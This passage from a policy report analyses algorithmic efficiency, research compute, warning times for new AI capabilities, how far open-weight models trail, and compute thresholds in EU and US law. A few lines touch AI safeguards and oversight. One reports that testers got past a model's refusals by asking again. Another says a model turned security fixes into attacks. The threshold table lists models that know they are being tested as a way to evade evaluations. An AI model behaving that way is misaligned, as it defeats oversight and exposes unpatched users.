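Only the right-hand column shows how much the new methods would gain under a freeze. The correction lowers the gain from 3.3x to 2.5x, or by about a quarter on a log scale. If the company compares its methods every few months, its compute grows less between comparisons and the correction is smaller.

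A quarter and 88% can both be right because they measure different things. The MIT figure describes the lead modern methods have built over a 2012 design, after training runs grew many thousandfold. An overseer considering a freeze needs to know how much of next year's gain depends on next year's larger runs. In an example from the MIT study, if developers train mixture-of-experts Transformers on ever more compute, efficiency seems to improve about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't improve at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

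Davidson stresses that his numbers are made up, so they illustrate the method but do not show how large the correction should be. Companies could measure it by training models with their current methods at last year's scale and publishing how much compute last year's methods would need to match the result. His defence also covers only comparisons over short intervals, so the objection still applies to the public estimates spanning 2012 to 2023, a period when compute grew enormously.

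### Research compute as an input

Even if new methods worked equally well at every scale, developers would still need chips to find them. A method that looks promising in a small trial can fail in a large run. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many such cases, which Epoch AI cites as evidence that large experiments are hard to avoid. A method whose benefits appear only at scale may also look useless to a laboratory that can't afford to test it there.

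*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses this dependence to forecast AI progress. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long humans need for the software tasks that an AI agent completes at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

Their model has two parts. The horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency (A) improves according to the amount of compute spent on experiments (E):

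growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that ideas become harder to find as methods improve. The growth rate of A can stay steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and the horizon then all grow in proportion to the research budget. If growth in a developer's R&D compute slows from 4x a year to 2x, its logarithmic growth rate halves, and the horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven.

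The result depends on the main model's assumption that experiment compute is the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues make this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, and they state that it rules out a software intelligence explosion. In an appendix, they add research labour as another input. Suppose labour has a weight of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45, λ equals β, and both inputs grew 4x a year before the slowdown. If compute growth then falls to 2x a year while labour keeps growing at 4x, the horizon doubles every 11 months. With enough AI researchers, labour could grow faster than before.

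Whitfill and colleagues test one prediction of the model, that the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute when the methods stay the same. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes models of several sizes trained with the same methods. One common slope accounted for 91% of the variation over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the trend flattened at the top. Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, and correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The test does not examine the assumption about experiments, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other models could predict the same line.

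One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown delays the predicted arrival of agents that complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For agents that succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

METR's findings at Anthropic are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the model, because faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. If compute is the only input, Anthropic must have increased its experiment compute much faster than its training compute. If labour is also an input, AI systems doing research work could explain the speed-up.

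### Who gets credit for Anthropic's acceleration

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance, as Lorica reports, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this gives AI credit for chips. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

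Suppose AI makes Anthropic's researchers K times as productive. With the same chips, progress speeds up by K^0.55, which is 1.46x if K is 2. The researchers now have more ideas than they can test, so each extra chip is worth more. If the price per chip stays the same however many the company uses, it keeps adding chips until compute has also grown K-fold. That speeds up progress by another K^0.45, or 1.37x, for a total of 2x.

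Measured in logarithms, AI supplied 55% of this gain and compute 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, applies this split to METR's 80%. This attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, and leaves 20% to other causes. Dividing METR's central estimate of a 1.9x speed-up the same way gives about 1.33x from AI, 1.26x from R&D compute and 1.14x from everything else.

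The recalculation assumes that Anthropic can buy or reassign chips at a constant cost, which Tadepalli concedes is probably false. To get more research compute, a company has to buy chips or take them from training and customers, and both become more expensive as it adds more. The table shows how the split changes if the cost of an additional chip rises with every doubling of R&D compute.

| Rise in cost per doubling of R&D compute | Extra R&D compute if AI doubles researchers' output | AI's share | Compute's share | Other causes |
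|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0x | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| 1.5x | 1.40x | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| 2x | 1.28x | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| 2.5x | 1.23x | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| No extra compute available | 1.0x | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Tadepalli's threshold is the 2.5x row, where AI accounts for four-fifths of the combined gain from AI and compute. He thinks such a steep rise is unlikely. Anthropic's accounts do show some increase, in the premium it paid for short-term compute in the third quarter. If that premium were typical of the extra research compute, AI's share would be well above 44%.

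The split would also change if Anthropic reallocated its chips slowly. But AI would reach the same four-fifths only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by that, because he expects frontier laboratories to review their compute allocation every month. By Epoch AI's estimate, AI companies pay more for R&D compute than for staff. If their budgets reflect how much labour and compute each add to progress, labour's weight should be below 0.55 rather than above it. At 0.4, AI's share would fall to 32%.

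Labour and compute may also be worse substitutes for each other than the formula allows. Anthropic's staff told METR they were short of ideas and compute but no longer of code, which suggests that extra research labour adds little without extra chips. In that case, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the joint gain stays under 75% even if costs rise fourfold with every doubling.

Tadepalli infers the growth in Anthropic's R&D compute from the company's incentives, not from measurements of how it used its chips. The public accounts are consistent with this inference, because Anthropic's total compute bill roughly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, from $3.3 billion to nearly $10 billion. However, part of the increase came from higher prices and serving customers, and chips rented in the summer cannot explain gains from the previous winter. Quarterly figures for R&D compute,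 which Anthropic's proposal on compute allocation could provide, would test the inference directly.

METR may have credited AI with the effects of the extra compute, on the grounds that Anthropic would not have wanted those chips without AI to use them. This would reconcile the two figures, because removing the AI would have removed the whole joint gain, while removing the extra chips would have removed 45% of it. The shares add up to more than 100% because each driver multiplies the other, as in the simple example with training compute and algorithms.

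The 45% matters to an overseer who can restrict chips but not AI assistance. With R&D compute frozen, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive, rather than twice, to double the pace of progress. Tadepalli therefore gives more support to limits on R&D compute. A freeze would slow such an acceleration but not prevent it, because labour can keep growing.

The cause of the acceleration also matters under rules already in force. Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for a dramatic acceleration. The pace must double, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating research instead of faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that the company has met both. On Tadepalli's figures, more than a third of the acceleration came from compute, so the company could dispute that it met the second condition, even if it wanted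 the compute because of its AI.

### DeepSeek and the rebound in spending

The best-known example of an efficiency gain that seemed to need less money is V3, a model the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips, yet Sanderson and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to or worse than V3's. At $2 an hour, the final runs would cost about $5.6 million for V3 and $62 million for Llama. This comparison leaves out experiments, the two models used different chips and methods, and some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures.

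When DeepSeek followed V3 with R1, a reasoning model, many commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips, but Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that they would buy more. A tenfold saving in compute fitted the trend. Over a decade, the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance had fallen about 3x a year, while spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold.

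Epoch AI gives two reasons why savings can raise spending. First, better methods make a large training run more attractive because the same money buys a stronger model. DeepSeek's changes to the network should help at the largest scales too, unlike distillation, which mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper. Second, cheaper AI can replace other things people pay for, above all human labour, so customers buy much more of it.

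Whether total spending rises depends on how readily AI replaces those other things, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. While AI is a small part of the economy, its share of all spending changes roughly in proportion to

price^(1 − elasticity)

If better methods cut the price of AI sixfold, an elasticity of 1.5 raises AI's share of spending about 2.4-fold. An elasticity of 0.5 cuts the share to about 41% of its previous level, and an elasticity of 1 leaves it unchanged. Developers' chip purchases follow spending, so after the same improvement in algorithms, an overseer who counts chips would see demand rise if the elasticity is 1.5 and fall if it is 0.5.

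Many people defended the rising-demand view with the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption. Epoch AI thinks the analogy is weak. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces consumption overall, and more fuel-efficient cars have mainly saved fuel. The evidence from computing is mixed. US spending on computing rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000 as prices fell sharply, but then shrank as a share of the economy even as computers kept getting cheaper.

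The growth in spending since DeepSeek has so far supported Epoch AI's view, with capital expenditure at the five largest American cloud companies rising about 70% a year. That does not prove that efficiency caused the growth, because investors who expected AI to become valuable would have bought more chips anyway, and the same expectation would have drawn more researchers into improving the methods. The evidence is stronger against the prediction that efficiency would cut spending, because spending rose instead.

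DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on shipments of advanced chips were. DeepSeek's success shows that a developer short of chips can still make large efficiency gains. The company still wanted more chips after making those gains, as the performance argument predicts.

Epoch AI expects the pattern to end if new uses for AI stop appearing. If nearly everyone already had a good enough chatbot and larger models added little, a method that halved the cost would mainly cut spending in half. Chip purchases would then level off or fall while the compute needed for a given capability kept shrinking. An overseer who watched only spending could mistake continuing algorithmic progress for a slowdown.

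## Calculating how much warning each driver gives

Warning time is the interval between the first sign outsiders can detect and the arrival of the capability it announces. To estimate it, an analyst adds up the steps that remain after the sign appears and subtracts the time somebody takes to notice it:

warning time = time from first sign to finished model − delay in noticing the sign

Data centres give the longest warning. Epoch AI finds that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years. If an observer notices a site four months after work begins and the first training run there takes three months, the warning is 12 to 42 months. Some delay in noticing is normal because Epoch AI dates construction from images, permits and company statements,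 which arrive at irregular intervals.

The warning from spending-driven progress is getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that developers once needed only to rent small amounts of computing. By the 2020s they had to buy tens of thousands of chips, and to grow further they have to build large data centres and expand chip factories.

New chips give a year or more of warning, since designers usually announce a generation that far ahead. Software has no such delay. Trask points out in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* that cloud providers need months to buy and install new chips, while a company can install a software improvement the day after inventing it.

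| Source of progress | First sign | Steps that remain | Rough warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data centres | Grid requests, permits, cleared land | Construction, installation, training | 1 to 3.5 years |
| Better chips | Designer's announcement | Production, delivery, installation, training | A year or more |
| A larger run on existing chips | Usually none in public | Reassigning chips, training | Weeks to months, for insiders only |
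| A better algorithm | Usually the finished model | Trials, training | Weeks for insiders, possibly none for outsiders |

A building site also shows how much computing capacity is coming, but not what AI systems will be able to do with it. For a site due to open in 19 months, each operation will accomplish 5.7 times as much by then if algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, and 38 times as much if they become 10x more efficient. An observer could predict the number of chips quite accurately and still be wrong about the effective compute by a factor of almost seven.

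### Chips that are already installed

Unused capacity is computing power that a developer could redirect to a training run without buying anything. It includes idle chips, but also chips that serve customers or run experiments. The more unused capacity a developer has, the less warning an efficiency gain gives.

Suppose a capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, and a developer's largest run so far used 10²⁶. If its training runs grow 5x a year, it will reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 17 months, and its purchases would probably be visible during that time. Now suppose its researchers find a method that cuts the requirement sixfold. The run then needs only 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 87,000 H100s for 90 days. OpenAI had roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the run would use about 5% of them. The wait falls from 17 months to 90 days, and the developer makes no purchase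 that outsiders could see.

A company that size could even do the original run immediately, using about 520,000 chips, or 31% of its stock. It would have to turn away many customers or stop many experiments, and the chips would need fast connections to one another. The better method takes less computing, so an overseer should not expect the disruption that might otherwise have revealed the run.

The reserve grows whenever developers add chips faster than they enlarge their runs. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories, which could rent some of it. OpenAI and Anthropic may absorb a lot of it in the next few years. They would then have less to rent from others but more of their own to reassign.

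### How long a smaller actor needs

Efficiency gains also determine when others can copy a capability. If it needs N operations today and methods improve by a factor g each year, it will need N ÷ gᵗ operations after t years. An actor who can afford H operations catches up when the two are equal, so

t = ln(N ÷ H) ÷ ln(g)

An actor with a tenth of the compute has N ÷ H = 10. At 3x a year, t is ln(10) ÷ ln(3) = 2.303 ÷ 1.099, or about 2.1 years.

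| Algorithmic gain per year | A tenth of the compute | A tenth of the budget, with hardware improving 1.49x | A hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 1.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 2.6 years |
| 10x | 1.0 years | 0.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 60x | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |

The analyst adds hardware gains by multiplying g by the yearly improvement in price-performance. This applies to an actor with a fixed budget who keeps buying or renting current chips, not one stuck with old ones. Yearly budget growth is another multiplier. If the smaller actor doubles its spending every year, this combines with 3x from algorithms and 1.49x from hardware to give 8.9x a year, and the wait falls from 1.5 years to just over one.

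The right g is the catch-up rate, which is very uncertain. The uncertainty affects the wait less than it might because the wait depends on the logarithm of g. Raising the rate 20-fold, from 3x to 60x, shortens the wait by a factor of only 3.7.

Overestimating N also makes t too long. If an analyst thinks the leader used five times as much compute as it did, the error is 0.7 years when g is 10x a year. If a government halves H by restricting a rival's chips, t increases by ln(2) ÷ ln(g), which is about 7.6 months at 3x, 3.6 months at 10x and two months at 60x.

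### Testing the formula on open-weight models

Open-weight models provide a test, because anyone can see when they match an older closed model. One early pair fits well. In Epoch AI's tables, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fifteen months later, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored almost the same with 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventh as much. That implies an efficiency gain of 4.8x a year, though the margin of error on each score spans more than 15 points.

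The lags in 2026 are much shorter. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months on its general capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on METR's time horizons. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from the release of the first public closed model with an equal score to the day the open model's weights became public. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on its release in November, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December.

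Hacking skills spread to open-weight models more slowly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap on Epoch AI's cyber index. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train for.

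For each lag, the table uses the formula to show the yearly gain needed if the follower had a tenth of the leader's compute, and the share of the leader's compute the follower must have had if the yearly gain was 10x.

| Measurement | Lag | Gain needed with a tenth of the compute | Share of compute needed at 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 500,000x | 67% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 average | 4 months | 1,000x | 46% |
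| Mozilla | 4.4 months | 530x | 43% |
| AISI, hacking | 4–7 months | 52x–1,000x | 26–46% |
| Barry, hacking | 6–7 months | 52x–100x | 26–32% |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months | 16x–32x | 15–22% |

Methods don't improve 1,000x a year, so something else must shorten the lag. Part of the explanation is timing. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leaders typically finish a model three months before releasing it, a four-month lag is actually seven months, and the required gain falls to 52x a year, within MIRI's range. Distillation would shorten the lag too. The compute gap may also be smaller than it looks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 16 times the compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, but the interval around its GPT-5 estimate alone spans a factor of ten.

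The observed lag is safer to plan around than the calculated one. At 10x growth a year, the formula predicts that a follower with a tenth of the compute will lag by a full year, which is two to three times the typical lag in 2026. The lag could also shrink further. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates the gap would close in about 11 months, though two fitted lines are weak evidence for a forecast that far ahead.

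### When the gap leaves time for defence

Under the access and performance effects that Pilz and colleagues describe, smaller actors can keep reaching the leader's past capabilities without ever matching its current ones. If methods improve 6x a year, an actor with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's current capability in 1.3 years, and one with a thousandth takes 3.9 years. But after those 1.3 years, the leader's unchanged budget buys ten times as much effective compute, so the leader is as far ahead as before and probably has capabilities nobody else has seen.

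That result assumes constant budgets, equal access to new methods, and actors who use only models they train themselves. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept their methods secret, which widens the gap. Stolen or published weights close it at once, and a performance ceiling can also close it. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra computing has improved their accuracy little since.

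The leader can use its head start to test for a dangerous capability, warn others and build defences before the capability spreads. Pilz and colleagues call this interval the critical period. It is long enough only if there is time to find the weakness, fix it and get the fix to everyone exposed. If those steps take one, two and six months, the defence needs nine months, and AISI's figure of four to seven is too short. A company that updates its own servers within weeks would have enough time.

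There are several situations where the critical period gives little or no protection:

- **Attack is easier than defence.** A very good protein model may still fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly weaker one.
- **The dangerous model is small.** AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used in the same year. A small specialised model need not appear first at a big spender.
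- **Capability jumps.** Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* places Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend on hacking benchmarks. Defenders who had planned around the trend lost those months. AISI says its measured lag does not predict how soon open models will match that jump.
- **The fix reveals the flaw.** Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an open model, GLM 5.3, that turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Here the defender has only the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it.

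Once weights are public, cost and safeguards do little to hold attackers back. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older models, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

If the leaders pause at a dangerous capability and the next actor has a tenth of their compute, efficiency gains of 6x a year would let that actor catch up in about 1.3 years, or sooner if it buys more chips. Pilz and colleagues think a longer pause might require global coordination and strict oversight of computing. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, suggest that governments prepare such measures early, especially for capabilities that are hard to defend against.

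### If AI speeds up its own development

The formula assumes a steady rate of efficiency progress. Warning would be shortest if the rate itself kept rising, as in a software intelligence explosion. Chips and staff stay fixed in that scenario, so accounts, customs records and satellite images would show nothing new.

Tadepalli's October 2026 model separates two ways AI helps AI research. Capability, used here in a narrower sense than elsewhere, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing does on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but everyone still has to wait for the tasks only people can do. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks and the supply of AI labour never grows.

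Ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Tadepalli measures whether progress can overcome this with a "return", the number of doublings obtained when cumulative research effort doubles. If the return is above one, each round of progress adds more than enough research capacity to produce the next.

efficiency return = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research effort = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

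Both rates are yearly growth in logarithms, equivalent to about 2.5x and 2.4x a year. Tadepalli uses growth in laboratory staff for research effort.

Tadepalli calculates the capability return from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. After adjusting for how much the human-only tasks slow the rest, he gets a capability return of 3.45. The capability condition therefore holds comfortably, while the efficiency condition barely holds.

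To allow for error, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above one (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability return above one | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above one | 7% |
| Neither above one | 7% |

The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two returns is more robust, and it held in 80% of simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

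Even if both conditions hold, an explosion could begin slowly. In the model's long-run equation, each doubling of cumulative research raises the growth rate by only about 5% if the efficiency return is 1.07, but doubles the growth rate if the return is 2.

The model's largest omission is computing for training and experiments. It counts only the chips that run AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for testing their ideas cannot slow progress in the model. According to Tadepalli's own sources, research effort grows by 1.15 a year in logarithms, instead of 0.86, if it includes spending on experiments. The efficiency return then falls to 0.80, which is too low for an explosion and at the edge of the range in the simulations.

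Other omissions suggest that progress could be faster than the model predicts. In the model, AI never fully automates research, and AI that chooses research directions better than any human counts only as a gain in efficiency. The inputs also cover different periods, since staff growth is measured from late 2022 and most of the efficiency figure is based on later prices. Nobody has directly measured how well AI labour can substitute for human researchers across tasks, so Tadepalli borrowed that number from models of economic growth.

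### Looking for an acceleration in benchmark scores

Outsiders might hope to detect an acceleration inside a laboratory from the models it releases. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested this with four measures: its general index, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. It fitted eight curves to the early data for each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models, mainly over the following six months.

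Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit was usually two separate lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others, but several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no tools, or because it has little data from before reasoning models. The other three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where RL works best because a computer can check the answers.

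Dating a change is just as difficult. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The 90% interval for the date of that change runs from March 2023 to August 2024, even though the data continue to December 2025.

A rough calculation shows why the delay is so long. A strong model's score is uncertain by about 4 points either way. If the index normally rises 15.5 points a year, a new trend has to continue for some time before a model's score differs from the old trend by more than that uncertainty.

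| Speed-up | Extra points per year | Time to gain 4 extra points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.5 | 31 months |
| 1.4x | 6.2 | 8 months |
| 1.9x | 13.9 | 3.5 months |

These are minimum times, because only 17 models set a new record on the index in the four years Epoch AI studied, about one every three months. A gentle explosion like Tadepalli's central estimate could continue for years before it became noticeable. A doubling would be visible within a few months, but a single unusually good model could look the same.

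Mythos Preview raised that problem in the spring of 2026. On Anthropic's index it looked like six months of progress in two months, while outside estimates placed it on trend on Epoch AI's index. A reader later pointed out that both figures came from the same Anthropic data, with one converted to the other scale. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations: chance, an unusually large training run, general skills that carry over to longer tasks, and AI making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. He favoured the first two. In an internal survey, Anthropic's researchers said Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Todd cited an outside estimate of 1.6x and thought a gain of that size would speed up progress by only about 1.2x.

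Mythos had also exceeded the range of METR's test. Todd estimated that it could complete 40-hour tasks half the time, but the longest task in the test takes 30 hours. He suggested watching the next one or two releases, along with signs that are harder to game, such as revenue and chip rental prices. Revenue at the leading companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. The price of renting chips, which had historically fallen about 30% a year, was rising. Either trend could also reflect ordinary commercial success, and neither would reveal a method that a laboratory had not yet used in a product.

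## Choosing what to regulate

Efficiency gains give outsiders little warning, so a rule has to be in place before the models it covers appear. Policymakers also have to base the rule on something officials can measure. The measurement can be a trigger, which determines which models or companies the rule covers, or a limit that developers must not exceed. Governments use training compute as a trigger today, and an international agreement could use it as a limit.

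| Trigger or limit | Drivers it reaches | Who can verify it | Easiest way around it | What makes it go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Spending, hardware | The developer, or an auditor with its job records | Better methods, distillation | Every gain in efficiency |
| Company revenue | None directly | Accountants | Building strong models while selling little | Cheaper training, which lets small firms reach the same capability |
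| Research spending | Spending, some algorithms | Accountants with internal figures | Using a partner's chips, relabelling work | Cheaper training, more slowly |
| Capability tests | All three | Evaluators with access to the model | Weak testing, models that know they are being tested | Tests that become too easy |
| Chip export controls | Spending and hardware abroad | Customs and licensing officials | Smuggling, renting | Every gain in efficiency |
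| Pretraining loss | All three, in pretraining only | Evaluators who can run the model on secret text | Moving work into RL | Better RL |
| Research compute | Spending, some algorithms | An auditor with the full job records | Unlogged chips, relabelling work | Growth in the company's total compute |

### The thresholds already in law

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the Act's preamble, this total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, as well as pretraining. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will. It may then argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, based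 on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users, and it can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, combines two tests. A model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and RL. Its developer is a *large* frontier developer if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but only large ones must publish a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the state lets companies design their own safeguards because they hold most of the expertise, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims.

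New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. 机器之心 reports that it also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

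AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this emphasis on transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But the laws still use a prescriptive numerical threshold to decide who has to be transparent, and that threshold also becomes outdated as AI changes.

### How fast a fixed threshold loses its meaning

The table shows how much training compute it would take in later years to reach a capability that required 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect.

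| Start of year | Efficiency improves 3x a year | 6x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 10²³ |

To keep covering the same capability, lawmakers would have to halve the threshold every 7.6 months if efficiency improves 3x a year, every 4.6 months at 6x and every 3.6 months at 10x. California's procedure is slower. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions once a year, starting in 2027, and the legislature would then have to pass them.

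This has already happened to the EU's compute threshold. GPT-4's training run used about twice the threshold amount, and fifteen months later Qwen2-72B nearly matched GPT-4 with a run that used less than a third of it. EU negotiators had agreed on the threshold only six months before Qwen2-72B came out.

A fixed threshold also becomes too broad, because developers keep enlarging their biggest runs. The April version of *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 roughly 100 to 300 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and 45 to 150 will exceed 10²⁶, the threshold the United States used in a short-lived export framework. A regulator could thus have too many models to examine and still miss strong ones below the threshold.

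They also consider a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. This would keep the number of new models covered steady at 14 to 16 a year. But the threshold rises when the biggest spender spends more, which makes it easier for the most efficient developers to stay below it. If the largest run is 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁶, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below it.

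Critics made a version of this argument before the 2026 evidence existed. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that the laws of the time assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the path to stronger models, just as companies were turning to reasoning methods. Epoch AI estimates that, with reasoning techniques, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training without them, which cuts the total about ninefold. At that ratio, a developer could match an older run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and stay just under 10²⁶.

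Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the number is a simple first filter, not a measure of danger. A developer can apply it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The EU's law works this way, since the Commission can add models below the line and developers can contest their status above it. This defense holds if the filter catches too many models, but not if it misses strong ones, because a regulator then has no reason to look at them. The Commission, unlike California, can adjust its number without a new law. Its research service has commissioned an outside study of the question, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025).

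### Claude models below the line

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. This is a good test of each trigger. The spending line in the table is invented.

| Trigger | Would it cover most 2026 Claude models? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | No | Anthropic's own figures |
| Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Many, perhaps not most | Some models took far less than 10²⁶, and Anthropic has not said how much less |
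| Revenue above $500 million | Yes, if it covers all of a company's models | Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for compute in one quarter |
| R&D compute above $1 billion a year | Yes, on the same condition | About $6.7 billion in that quarter |
| Capability at or above o3's (AECI 149) | Yes, for the leading models | Scores from 169.9 for Fable 5 to 179.4 for Fable 5.2 |
| Pretraining loss below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's | Yes, for the leading models | 0.250 or lower from April, against 0.279 |
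| Chip export controls | No | They don't restrict an American developer's use of chips at home |

SB 53 applies its compute and revenue tests together, so Anthropic's revenue does not bring a smaller model under the law. The law would not cover a company that had never trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, however large the company was. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without crossing that threshold.

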